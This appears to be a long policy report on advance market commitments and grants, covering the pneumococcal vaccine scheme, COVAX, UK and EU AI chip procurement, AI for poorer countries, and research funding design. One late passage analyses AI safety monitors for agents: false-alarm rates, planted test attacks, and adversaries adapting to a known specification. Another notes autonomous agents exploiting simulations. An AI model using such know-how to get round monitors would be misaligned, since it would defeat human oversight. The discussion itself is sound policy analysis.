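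Rotavirus vaccine is an imperfect comparison. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned, notes that an earlier rotavirus vaccine had a rare but serious side effect, and that the World Health Organization (WHO) kept age limits on its successors until 2009. Rotavirus vaccine also had worse shortages. Kremer and colleagues treat those shortages as evidence for the AMC because they suggest that companies expanded faster when they had a commitment, but manufacturing trouble would produce the same pattern. Some of the 67 million is probably due to these circumstances rather than to the AMC.

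The consultants also compared Gavi's countries with the 50 next-richest countries, which had no access to the scheme. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage was 1.7 times as high in Gavi's countries, but rotavirus vaccine coverage was lower. Gavi's ordinary support alone can't explain that difference. The comparison is still far from proof that the scheme raised coverage, because the WHO had recommended the pneumococcal vaccine in 2007 and a well-funded campaign had been promoting it for years.

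Estimates of lives saved vary widely. Boston Consulting Group put the deaths prevented through 2015 at 230,000 to 290,000 and expected more than 3 million by 2030. Kremer and colleagues give 700,000 for roughly the first decade, a figure that public reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* would like someone to test for robustness. A later model in *Reevaluating the impact and cost effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2024) attributes 697,000 prevented deaths to Pfizer's newer vaccine among children born between 2000 and 2030 in 112 countries. This estimate covers more countries and three decades of births, yet it is less than a quarter of the consultants' forecast. Part of the reason is probably that estimates of how many children pneumococcus kills were already falling when the consultants wrote.

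All of these figures measure the vaccine's effect, not the AMC's. Gavi decided in 2006 to offer the vaccine, before the donors made their pledge. The final evaluation also found that few national officials knew about the AMC or cited its long-term price as a reason to adopt the vaccine. They responded to the burden of disease, Gavi's advocacy and whether doses were available soon. If the AMC sped up the rollout, it did so mainly through the factories and Gavi's staff, who had commitments to meet.

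Kremer and colleagues reply that the vaccine is such good value that even a small chance of speeding it up justified the scheme. A rough calculation partly supports this. If the whole $1.5 billion counts as extra cost, and each extra dose adds $4.50 for price and delivery, the AMC has to account for about 8% of the gap with rotavirus vaccine to save healthy years at $1,638 each. That was the average income per person in these countries in 2009 and the WHO's threshold for a highly cost-effective programme. To match a programme that saves a healthy year for $500, the AMC has to account for about 30% of the gap. It seems likely that it accounted for at least 8%, but whether it accounted for 30% is very uncertain.

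### What the critics say

*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the donors chose the wrong disease. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and poor countries lacked it because of its price. The first two vaccines to qualify were already in late trials when the donors chose the disease. GSK decided in 2004, a year before work on the AMC began, to build the $510 million Singapore factory that would supply poorer countries. Pfizer's case supports the scheme more, as the company said the AMC's orders prompted it to invest $200 million in an Irish factory in 2011.

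The donors knew all this. They wanted a quick test of whether the mechanism could get factories built, and testing it on a distant target could have taken fifteen years. But they also listed faster research among the scheme's objectives, and neither evaluation found evidence that research had sped up. Panacea Biotec, an Indian company, was the only one to say that the AMC had made it prioritize its vaccine, which by 2015 had got no further than first-stage trials. The Serum Institute of India brought a vaccine to market, but about five years later than planners had expected and with grants from the Gates Foundation. The pilot therefore provides little evidence on whether an AMC can get companies to develop a vaccine they aren't already working on, which was the original idea behind AMCs.

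Kremer and colleagues suspect that political pressure favors easy targets, because companies with nearly finished products have good reason to lobby for them and politicians would like successes before they leave office. They suggest launching several AMCs at once, some for near targets and some for distant ones.

MSF's second complaint is that most of the money went to two multinationals. Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund. Serum, whose executive director had predicted "maybe a few crumbs" for companies like his, won $75 million. Two days after Serum signed, the donors moved the remaining money to a new fund for COVID-19 (Usher, 2020, *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*).

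UNICEF tried to leave room for a third company by keeping money back, buying less in its first three rounds than its own forecasts called for. GSK and Pfizer told the consultants that they could not justify building beyond the orders they had, so they built less than they might have. Shortages of up to 29 million doses followed between 2012 and 2014, though technical problems in the factories were the main cause. The shortages delayed the vaccine in 23 countries, and up to 26 million children were born without access to it. A donor who wants both the most doses now and more competitors later has to decide which matters more, but the scheme never had a clear priority.

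The price is the most contested point. MSF thinks that donors with better information about costs could have set it below $3.50, and experts the consultants interviewed estimated that making another dose cost under $2. Serum later sold its vaccine for $2.00, 43% below the starting price, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower-income countries* (2020).

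Kremer and colleagues answer that a donor loses far more by offering too little than by offering too much. At a price of $2, a dose costs donors $3.55, including the average subsidy and $1 for delivery, minus the 20 cents the country pays. If other health programmes can save a healthy year of life for $500, that $3.55 would save 0.007 years elsewhere, while the dose saves 0.063, a net gain of 0.056. Cutting the price from $3.50 to $2 frees $1.50, enough to save 0.003 years elsewhere. The lower price is better only if the chance that companies turn it down is under 0.003/0.056, or about 5%. If other programmes can save a year for $150, the limit rises to 25%.

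The arithmetic is right, but it depends on a refusal being final. Companies negotiate, and both of these kept selling when the price fell to $2.90. The economists themselves think at least one would probably have joined for less than $3.50. The cost data MSF demanded would help a little, but a company's lowest acceptable price also depends on what price it fears other customers will then ask for. Countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose for the same kind of vaccine.

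The product profile drew less criticism than the price and may have mattered as much. It required particular strains, which committed the donors to vaccines that attach a separate sugar from each strain to a protein. This makes the vaccine the hardest in Gavi's range to manufacture. One company said it needed 150 researchers from the earliest stage. Merck and Sanofi, experienced vaccine makers, had struggled to bring one to market by 2015. The profile made medical sense, since a vaccine without the local strains would do little good, but it also suited the two companies that had already worked out how to make the required kind. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies will lobby over specifications to keep rivals out.

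### Combining push and pull for COVID-19

Under a pure AMC, companies pay for everything until they succeed. Suppose a company must spend $200 million on early trials that have a one-in-five chance of success and, if they succeed, $800 million on later trials and factories. With the AMC alone, the reward must be $1.8 billion for the company to break even on average. The sponsor has a one-in-five chance of paying it, so its expected cost is $360 million. If the sponsor instead gives a $200 million grant for the early trials, the reward can drop to $800 million, and the expected cost is still $360 million ($200 million plus a fifth of $800 million).

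The grant reduces the promise a company has to trust from $1.8 billion to $800 million, and it lets small companies take part even if they could never raise the first $200 million. It doesn't make the research cheaper, at least for a company that can bear the risk. The drawback is that the sponsor must choose whom to fund before the trials, when the companies know more about their chances than it does.

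In 2020 the US government used both methods under Operation Warp Speed, its programme for COVID-19 vaccines. It promised Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses, or $20 each, payable only if regulators authorized the vaccine. Moderna, a much smaller company that had never sold a product, got roughly $950 million for development and about $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Regulators authorized both vaccines that December, so the two contracts can't show which method works better. They are also weak evidence about poor countries, because any company with a working vaccine could count on rich customers.

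COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, included a part that Gavi called an AMC. Health Policy Watch's *US$ 8.8 Billion Pledged For Gavi, The Vaccine Alliance* reported at the AMC's launch in June 2020 that it offered companies volume guarantees to set aside doses for lower-income countries. The original goal was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. A year after the launch, Gavi still expected to reach that total in January 2022 despite severe delays, according to Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Gavi Board strengthens commitment to reaching the most vulnerable through routine immunisation* (2021). COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022.

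Rich countries had signed their own contracts earlier, and for more doses than they needed. Then in spring 2021 India restricted exports from the Serum Institute, which COVAX had relied on as its main supplier. The pneumococcal AMC had dealt with companies that doubted whether anyone would buy, but COVID-19 vaccine makers had more orders than doses. While factories are full, a promise to buy secures a place in the queue but doesn't produce more vaccine, and COVAX joined the queue late. Earlier funding for extra factories might have helped, as might penalties for late delivery.

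COVAX eventually delivered 2 billion doses to 146 economies. Gavi's *Protecting Our Future* estimates that these doses helped avert 2.7 million deaths in the lower-income economies. COVAX also differed from the pneumococcal scheme in how it bought and allocated vaccines, as a footnote in that scheme's final evaluation mentions. It struck separate deals with each company, and the WHO allocated the vaccines, so countries did not choose among products that had all met the same standard.

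Since the pandemic, when African countries were among the last to get vaccines, Gavi has set up a fund of up to $1 billion for vaccine makers in Africa, according to DevelopmentAid's *Gavi proposes US$ 189 million in new incentives to boost vaccine manufacturing*. The fund pays a manufacturer $10 million to $25 million for reaching a milestone, then 30 to 50 cents a dose. A $25 million milestone payment equals the bonus on 50 million doses at 50 cents each, so a company can earn much of its reward before many people have used its vaccine, which helps companies that are short of cash. Gavi has also proposed buying up to 70 million doses directly, which suggests that the bonus alone did not convince manufacturers they would have customers.

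### Why an AMC is harder to game

The pneumococcal scheme was harder to cheat than a Kaggle contest, where a cheater needs to fool one scoring program once. A vaccine company had to satisfy the WHO and the committee, then persuade governments to order its product year after year.

The committee's standard let it consider things that a score would miss. GSK's vaccine came in two-dose vials without preservative, which health workers had to learn to handle differently. The scheme accepted it only for Kenya in 2010, and for other countries in 2011 after an assessment of how Kenya had managed. But the standard was a minimum, and the fund paid the same subsidy for GSK's vaccine, which covered ten strains, as for Pfizer's, which covered thirteen.

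Only the countries could reward qualities above the minimum, by choosing between the products, and some did wait for the vaccine they preferred. Both companies also went beyond the profile by developing four-dose vials, which take up less refrigerator space and cost less per dose. The evaluators consider these vials the scheme's clearest influence on the products.

How carefully a country makes that choice depends partly on what it pays. Twenty cents is about 3% of the $7.00 a company received per subsidized dose, so a government could easily accept a mediocre product at that price, although it also had to supply the staff and cold storage. A higher payment would make countries choose more carefully, but it would also keep some children from getting the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues calculate that dropping the 20-cent charge would have been worthwhile if it had raised the number of doses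 by 5%, even compared with spending the money on a programme costing $150 per healthy year of life gained. India would have added 53% to the number of doses if it had taken part on the scale of an earlier childhood vaccine, so even a one-in-ten chance of persuading it to join would have justified dropping the charge. They conclude that the charge did little good for a vaccine whose qualities everyone knew, and they would keep it for products that don't exist yet.

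Payment per dose limits the damage if a poor product gets through, because the money stops when the orders stop. But it still pays for every dose bought, including those that health workers throw away. Countries also tend to ask for more than they will use. Both companies found that purchases in some years fell up to 20% short of what countries had said they needed. The fund paid only for actual orders, so the companies bore that loss. Their sales staff told the consultants that factory colleagues had begun to second-guess the forecasts and plan for less.

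The scheme guaranteed purchases of only 20% of the agreed doses in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third, and the manufacturers called this guarantee irrelevant. A larger guarantee would have given them more confidence, but at 80%, donors would have had to pay for vaccine even if no country wanted it.

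## Advance market commitments for AI

Computer chips are an obvious place to try an advance market commitment (AMC) in AI because, like vaccines, they don't change after they pass their tests. On 6 December 2026 the British government announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, under a scheme it called a first of its kind.

The three companies design hardware for inference, which means running a trained AI model. Most AI now runs on GPUs, chips that use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. OLIX is developing a range of chips, each specialized for one part of the work, according to Telecompaper's *AI chip start-up Olix wins equity investment from Sovereign AI fund*. Lumai's processors calculate with light instead of electrons, and Fractile designs chips, software and whole systems.

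### From a promise to three contracts

The British government announced its first advance market commitment for AI on 20 November 2025, in *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*. It offered to spend up to £100 million as a "first customer" for British start-ups that were building good AI hardware but struggling without investment. In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a House of Lords committee that the state would buy chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark. Ministers modelled the commitment on Britain's purchase of COVID vaccines, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. The science secretary, Liz Kendall, conceded that £100 million "sounds small" beside American and Chinese spending.

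In June 2026 the government raised the sum to £150 million and made it part of a £750 million budget for a supercomputer. The machine is for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free computing time. Another £250 million will buy specialized chips later, under the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The remaining £350 million is for hardware from established suppliers and for the data centre, according to the *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the science department (DSIT) to organizations that might house the machine.

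The government wrote in *A decisive shift to power British AI* that an AMC is supposed to be binding, but its own promise was weaker than that for most of its life. It offered "up to" a certain sum, subject to due diligence, so a company that spent its own money in early 2026 because of the promise was relying on a statement of intent. The government became bound only when it contracted with suppliers it had chosen. That is closer to the American contract with Pfizer in 2020 than to the pneumococcal fund, which was open to any manufacturer whose vaccine met the target product profile.

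The award was due in the summer, but at the end of July DSIT still described the AMC as "upcoming" and was only starting to look for a site, with replies due on 10 August. By December a different ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, was announcing the winners in *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). The search for a site, the change of ministry and the due diligence could each have held up the award. Researchers probably lost little, because the hardware isn't due to go live until early 2028. The delay would have mattered more to a young company that had budgeted for the money in August.

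It isn't clear how much the companies receive before they deliver. Narayan's letter described a purchase that would follow a successful test, which would be pull funding. The December announcement described early buying that would help the companies get their products to market, which could include advance payments. The timing affects how much of the money depends on the chips working. If a company's contract is worth £49 million, an equal third of the total, and the government pays on delivery, a company whose chips fail loses the full amount. If the government pays 60% in advance and can't recover the money, only about £20 million depends on the result.

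### Did the companies need it?

The scheme was meant for start-ups short of investment, but two of its winners had raised large sums. Fractile raised £165 million in May 2026, then over £500 million in November at a valuation above £5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). OLIX raised a nine-figure sum in August. An order of £49 million would be about a tenth of what Fractile had raised the month before.

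Investors may have been more generous because they expected a government order, in which case the promise worked before the government spent anything. Or they may have been ready to invest anyway, as GSK was ready to build its Singapore factory before anyone had designed the pneumococcal scheme. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and the government didn't set up a comparison that would help.

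Ministers also knew who the likely winners were. The hardware plan, published six months before the award, lists all three winners among Britain's leading firms. Lumai had welcomed the scheme on its blog four days after the first announcement, in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025). Kremer and colleagues warned that AMCs would come to favour products that were nearly finished, and this looks like an example. Still, Britain has few companies that design AI chips, so any award would have gone to firms that ministers already knew.

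The obstacle the government describes also differs from the hold-up problem that deterred vaccine makers. The market for AI chips is enormous and its customers are rich, but they hesitate to rely on unproven hardware. An early public customer mainly supplies evidence that the hardware works. Other buyers benefit from that evidence only if they can see it, so the scheme would benefit society more if the government published how the chips performed, including any that disappointed.

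### What does a chip have to beat?

In June the government said it would buy from companies whose hardware "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware". The tender presumably contained a more exact test, because that phrase alone is too vague to decide who should win a contract.

One chip can outperform another on speed or on cost per answer. Processing many people's requests together lowers the cost of each answer but makes everyone wait longer. Suppose one new chip answers three times as fast as the best GPU but costs 50% more per answer, and another is slower but costs 40% less. Someone talking to a chatbot would prefer the first, while a hospital research team running a million scans through a model overnight would prefer the second. Under a rule that rewarded only speed, the buyer would choose the wrong chip for the hospital, and probably for many users of a public research machine.

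The word "current" is also a problem. Early 2028 is about fourteen months after the December announcement. If the best commercial systems double in performance every two years, they will improve by about 50% in that time. A chip that is 50% better than its rivals when the company signs the contract would then only match them when researchers first use it. The government can avoid this by comparing each chip with the best hardware on sale at delivery, but then the company bears the risk that a rival improves faster than expected.

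If the test is sensible, whoever uses the machine gets cheaper and faster inference, with less electricity used per answer. DSIT controls access to the AI Research Resource, and Fractile's founder expects the users to include the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government.

An AMC for hardware can lower the cost of every AI system without bringing any system's objective closer to social value. The gain in the wider market depends on what people do with cheap inference, since the same chip can run a model that answers honestly or one that flatters its users. Cheaper chips would also make it profitable sooner for ad-funded chatbots to prolong conversations.

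### Jobs and sovereignty

The government also wanted British companies to win. Its June announcement referred to buying from "innovative startups and British firms", and RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether these were separate groups. The article concluded that Britain had favoured domestic companies without adopting full protectionism. Each foreign company this discourages leaves the winners with one fewer rival. In the same November package, ministers had celebrated investments in Britain by Groq and Cerebras, two American companies that already sold fast inference.

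The headline of the December announcement was 450 jobs, or £326,000 of contracts per job. That isn't the cost of creating a job, because the government gets hardware for the money. But the jobs add little benefit, because a chip designer whom Fractile hires would probably have had a good job elsewhere. The hardware plan estimates that Britain's semiconductor industry will be short of 10,400 workers by 2030.

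Sovereignty is a better argument. A country that depends on a few foreign suppliers can lose access through export controls or a sudden price rise, and the price of a chip doesn't reflect that risk. British design removes only part of the risk, because few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips and the government doesn't plan to replicate the whole supply chain. Sovereignty is also hard to write into a specification. The buyer could require a company to own its designs and keep its engineers in Britain, but a foreign company might acquire it a year later.

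### The state as buyer and investor

The state owned shares in two of the winners when it announced the contracts. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) announced on 3 August that the state's Sovereign AI fund had invested in OLIX. On 11 November, less than four weeks before the contracts, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced an investment in Fractile. Lumai had a different kind of public support. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the state, was to install Lumai's hardware in a test laboratory, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*.

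This overlap was government policy. In its hardware plan, the government described a pipeline in which the fund would invest in companies, work with ARIA to validate their technology, and prepare it for the public supercomputer. There is a case for this approach, because an investor learns things about a company that a purchasing department wouldn't, and a company with public capital can wait longer for payment.

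A state that owns shares in a chip company may be reluctant to reject its chips if they are mediocre. The direct financial conflict is probably small. If the state owned 2% of the company and a contract raised the company's value by £200 million, the stake would gain £4 million, far less than the contract cost. Embarrassment is a stronger motive. Officials who had bought shares in a company, announced its contract and promised jobs would find it hard to declare that its product had failed. An AMC works only if the buyer is willing to do that. The pneumococcal scheme left the decision to an independent committee and to the countries.

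ARIA's laboratory could do some of the committee's work. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* explains that each of the laboratory's racks incorporates one unproven technology in a complete system, so that people can run models on it and compare the result with commercial products. But ARIA is itself a state agency that has backed one of the winners. The researchers who use the supercomputer might be better judges. They pay nothing, so price wouldn't deter them from using a poor chip, but they could choose between the new chips and the established ones if DSIT let them. The government could then take their choices into account when it spends the next £250 million.

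### Europe's common benchmark

The European Union has a more explicit plan, which Marco Ceccarelli of the European Commission presented in July 2026 in *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*. Suppliers compete in stages, and a group of buyers tests their systems and then buys the best ones.

In the first stage, up to ten projects receive about €1 million each, covering at most half their costs, to put a chip on a working circuit board. Each company must already have sent its finished chip design to a factory. It has six months to build the board, and the buyers' group then tests it for two months. The best performers earn an "AI Compute Excellence Label", and only they may apply for the second stage, where perhaps four teams get about €15 million each to build full racks. In the third stage, the buyers spend most of a €70 million budget on the systems that performed best.

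The benchmark covers speed, energy use, scaling to many chips, software, reliability and value for money. One criterion is relevance to European sovereignty, which will be harder to measure than energy use. Every entrant runs the same workloads under the same conditions, so losing companies can see where they fell short.

The buyers finish the list of workloads two months after the projects start, when the chips already exist. The benchmark therefore can't influence the design of the first chips, only the choice among them. It can influence the software, since the suppliers have four months to tune their programs to the known workloads. Contestants on Kaggle had the same opportunity with public test questions. The buyers could guard against such tuning by withholding a few models until the final test.

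Half of the EU's roughly €140 million goes to suppliers as development grants, and the other half pays for testing and purchases. National governments may double the total. The EU covers 25% of the costs of a large commercial buyer, 35% for a small company and 50% for a public body. Unless its national government contributes, a large cloud company would pay three-quarters of the price, while the countries that ordered pneumococcal vaccine paid about 3% of what the manufacturer received. A company paying that much is unlikely to order a rack it doesn't expect to use, so a purchase is much better evidence of quality, but buyers are also more likely to purchase very little.

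The buyers' group sets the test, runs it and makes the purchases. This keeps the test close to what customers need, but a member with ties to one supplier could push for workloads that favour that supplier. The Commission asks for safeguards, and the test reports inform formal procurement but do not replace it.

| | UK chip commitment | EU chip plan | UK R&D procurement scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
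| Public money | £150 million | About €140 million, up to €280 million with national funds | Up to £100 million |
| Who can enter | British firms favoured, rules unclear | Teams with an EU chip designer that owns the design | UK-registered start-ups and small firms |
| What they must show | Better than current hardware | Results on a common benchmark | A solution to a problem the government sets |
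| When money arrives | Unclear | Grants first, orders after testing | During development |

The last column describes a second British scheme, which covers software as well as hardware.

### Buying research for public services

The Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme pays small companies to develop AI for government departments and lets them keep their intellectual property. Officials valued the scheme at £80 million in an early notice, Stotles' *Request for Information*, and at £100 million when they opened the first competitions in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The early notice offered contracts to develop prototypes, so the scheme is mostly push funding, with government departments as the customers.

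Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four initial challenges: productivity in the National Health Service (NHS), AI for defence, more efficient computing, and the safe adoption of AI agents. Success is much easier to define and check for some of these than for others. An engineer can measure in an afternoon whether new software gets more work out of the same supercomputer. The NHS challenge calls for measurable gains in efficiency across the system, but the obvious measures are bad. A tool that shortens appointments would raise the number of patients seen per day, and some of them would come back because the doctor missed something.

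For a challenge like that, paying for development is the more cautious choice. After working with a prototype for six months, a department can learn what it should have asked for. It could then commit to buying the finished product, with repeat appointments counted against the time saved.

### AI services for poorer countries

Governments in low- and middle-income countries spend about $5.4 trillion a year on procurement, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. The Center, a think tank that works on global poverty, says AI is a small share of this spending today but will probably grow. If AI reached 1%, spending on it would be $54 billion a year, 36 times the size of the pneumococcal fund. The Center plans to spend a year consulting experts in procurement and market design, and developing tools to help these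 governments buy better AI and give companies a reason to build it.

Speech recognition for a language with few written records is a good candidate for an advance market commitment (AMC). Many of its speakers can't pay enough to attract a developer, as in the countries that AMCs first served, and a buyer can specify how accurate the software must be. The contract could require that it get no more than 15 words in 100 wrong on new recordings from each of five regions. The buyer would keep the recordings secret and collect fresh ones each year.

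Payment per use, which worked well for vaccines, is riskier for AI because a software company can fake demand cheaply. Suppose a government pays 5 cents for every question that a farm advice service answers, and each answer costs half a cent in computing. The company could send itself questions and keep 4.5 cents on each. To prevent this, the government would have to call a sample of the supposed farmers to check that they are real, or charge users a fee, which would drive away the poorest.

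A buyer who cares about harvests could pay for harvests instead. Suppose yields vary between farms by about 40% of the average and the service raises them by 5%. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs 16 × (40/5)², or about 1,000 farms with the service and 1,000 without, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At $50 a visit, that costs about $100,000, which a national programme could afford. The trial would also take at least one growing season. Unlike a vaccine, the service could change in that time, and the company may have replaced the underlying model twice by the end. The contract would therefore have to say which changes require a new test.

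### Commitments that a computer can check

Some buyers may want to pay "AI scientists", systems that generate hypotheses, plan experiments and carry out the work with little supervision. A commitment to buy their results could be "computable", meaning that a program checks whether the terms have been met and releases the money without a human judge.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that AI agents doing scientific research will need formal markets of some kind. They expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to fall towards zero while the cost of testing one stays high. Agents may also need contracts that execute automatically and reputations that others can verify, because human institutions such as peer review work too slowly.

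A program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so an advance market commitment with computable terms would work well for such proofs. The buyer still has to state the theorem correctly, and, as the Clay Mathematics Institute found, people may not understand a proof that a computer accepts.

Drugs are much harder to verify. A program could check that a molecule binds to its target in a simulation, but simulations are approximate, and Tomašev and colleagues note that autonomous agents are particularly good at finding exploits in them. Paying for simulated success would send laboratories many molecules that work only on a computer. The researchers recommend using simulations to filter candidates before real experiments, and warn that easily generated ideas could otherwise just move the backlog to the laboratory. A molecule that passes laboratory tests must still go through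 clinical trials, which depend on a limited supply of volunteers. The researchers cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion.

A commitment could instead pay on a laboratory result and make the agent's owner pay for the test. If a test costs $5,000 and the reward is $1 million, submitting a molecule is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.5%. Like the deposits some people propose for bug bounties, this charges submitters for the scarce resource, in this case laboratory testing. The program that releases the money then depends on the laboratory to report the result honestly, so the payout can't be verified by computation alone.

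### Could a government commit to buying safety?

Public money can do the most for AI safety work that no customer pays for, and much of AI safety is work of this kind. A company will pay for a tool that stops an AI agent from deleting the company's files, but less readily for one that stops the agent from harming strangers. Among these examples, the agent challenge in the Sovereign AI scheme is the closest to a purchase scheme. Its goal is an evidence-based and preferably automated way for security chiefs to judge the risk of a particular agent in a particular setting, or monitoring and controls that reduce the risk.

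Suppose a government went further and promised to buy any monitor that caught 90% of harmful actions and raised a false alarm on no more than 1% of harmless ones. If agents take a million actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that just meets this specification would catch 90 of the 100 harmful actions and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to check more than 100 alarms to find each real problem and would soon stop looking, so the government would owe money for a tool that nobody could use. If the specification allowed false alarms on only 0.01% of harmless actions, nearly half of the alarms would be real.

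To test a monitor, the buyer has to plant harmful actions and count how many it catches, but planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones. People who want to misuse an agent can also read the specification and adapt. A yearly payment that depended on catching fresh, secret attacks would solve some of these problems, much as repeat orders did for vaccines. It wouldn't help with rare catastrophes, because a monitor that has never encountered one has the same record whether or not it would catch one.

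Repairing software is more promising. A government could adopt the test from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and promise a fixed price for every working patch that a project's maintainers accept and keep for six months, with a share going to the maintainers for their time. Companies might split one repair into five, so the price would have to depend on how serious the flaw was. The contract would not cover flaws that nobody yet knows how to trigger, so the government would have to pay people to search for those without knowing what they would find.

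## Grants and what they reward

Grants are well suited to the search for software flaws that nobody yet knows how to trigger. Azoulay and Li (2022) argue in *Scientific Grant Funding* that grants suit research best when both the finding is worth more to society than anyone could charge for it and nobody can describe the solution in advance. In the 1970s the US National Science Foundation gave a young computer scientist, Ronald Rivest, a grant for "concrete computational complexity". He and two colleagues used it to develop RSA, an encryption method that later helped make online payments secure. No committee could have written a target product profile for RSA beforehand, because nobody would have known to ask for it.

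Grant reviewers set the objective before the work starts, by choosing which plans to fund. Researchers are then fairly free until they next apply for a grant or a job, when other people judge their results. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to support three projects. Reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and thought the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, would almost certainly fail. The NIH gave him the money and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the result. But he has said that his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't had strong evidence by the time the grant came up for renewal.

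### Longer grants and bolder work

Most scientists in Capecchi's position probably do what the reviewers advise. Suppose a safe project has a 90% chance of a publishable result worth 1 to society, and a bold project has a 20% chance of a result worth 10. The bold project is worth 2 on average and the safe one 0.9. But if a scientist who gets no result loses the laboratory, the safe project gives a 90% chance of keeping it and the bold one only 20%. A funder that forgives an early failure removes that reason to choose the safe project.

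*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; journal version 2011) tested this by comparing two ways of funding biologists. The typical NIH grant paid for a specified project for three to five years, and renewal depended on results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, funded people instead of projects. It supported them for five years, was lenient at the first review, and provided two more years of funding if it ended their appointment. The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on the NIH, giving more weight to those who most resembled the Hughes group.

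The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also moved further from their previous topics and published 35% more "flops", papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work. Flops made up about the same share of papers in both groups, so it is doubtful that they are a sign of riskier work, as Azoulay and colleagues suggest. The difference at the top is more striking, with the share of papers in the most-cited 1% roughly 40% higher for the Hughes scientists.

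The institute picked people it expected to do brilliant work, and the weighting can correct only for differences that show up in a scientist's record. The institute also paid well, and its name may have attracted citations. The study is therefore better evidence for the effect of the whole package than for the effect of any single feature.

A survey experiment suggests that longer grants alone do little to change how researchers work. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) offered academics a hypothetical grant of a randomly chosen size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years), and asked which two changes it would allow them to make, such as working faster or taking on riskier projects. Longer grants made tenured professors somewhat more willing to take risks, but the effects of grant design were small, and researchers valued extra money far more than extra time. People may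 not know how they would behave with ten years of secure funding, but the answers fit the idea that tolerance for failure and the choice of researchers matter more than a grant's length.

Funders can tolerate failure more easily than laboratories because they hold many projects at once. Azoulay and Li imagine 200,000 projects that cost $1 million each and have the same tiny chance of curing cancer. They put the chance that at least one succeeds at 87%, which is right if each project has a one-in-100,000 chance. However, their paper gives the individual chance as 0.00001 percent, which is a hundred times smaller and would leave the $200 billion portfolio with a 2% chance. Reviewers of real proposals couldn't tell those two probabilities apart, so the case for a bold portfolio relies partly on unverified odds.

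### Small grants to small firms

Grants to companies allow a cleaner test. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied the US Department of Energy's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives a first award of about $150,000 and then lets winners apply for about $1 million. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many awards there would be, because a separate office set that number. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser were therefore much alike, and any later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

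*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier version of the study, used data on 7,436 applicant firms. The first award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. The youngest firms gained most. The venture capital result barely changed between versions, but the patent result changed more. The 2014 paper reported three times as many patents within three years, while the National Academies cite the published version for a rise of at least 30% in patents weighted by citations. These are different measures, but the direction of the patent effect seems more reliable than its size.

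The $1 million awards had almost no measurable effect. Nearly 40% of first-stage winners never applied for one. Firms that had already attracted investors were especially likely not to apply, partly because the rules excluded firms that were majority-owned by investors or had changed their business strategy, so the larger grants went to the remaining firms.

Howell also found that the officials' ranking of firms did not predict which ones later succeeded. The grants worked because firms spent the money on prototypes that investors could inspect. NIH reviewers seem to do better. Azoulay and Li cite research in which reviewers' scores predicted a project's output even after accounting for the applicant's publication record. It may be easier to judge a professor with twenty years of papers than a company that is a few months old.

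Officials can also make grants less effective by specifying too narrowly what they want. Howell's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her work for the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares two kinds of US Air Force competition. The conventional kind set narrow topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. The open kind, which started after 2018, let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition raised a firm's venture funding and patenting, and the chance that the military would adopt its technology. Winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on any of these. Part of the difference arose because open competitions drew newer firms, but openness also helped firms that entered both kinds.

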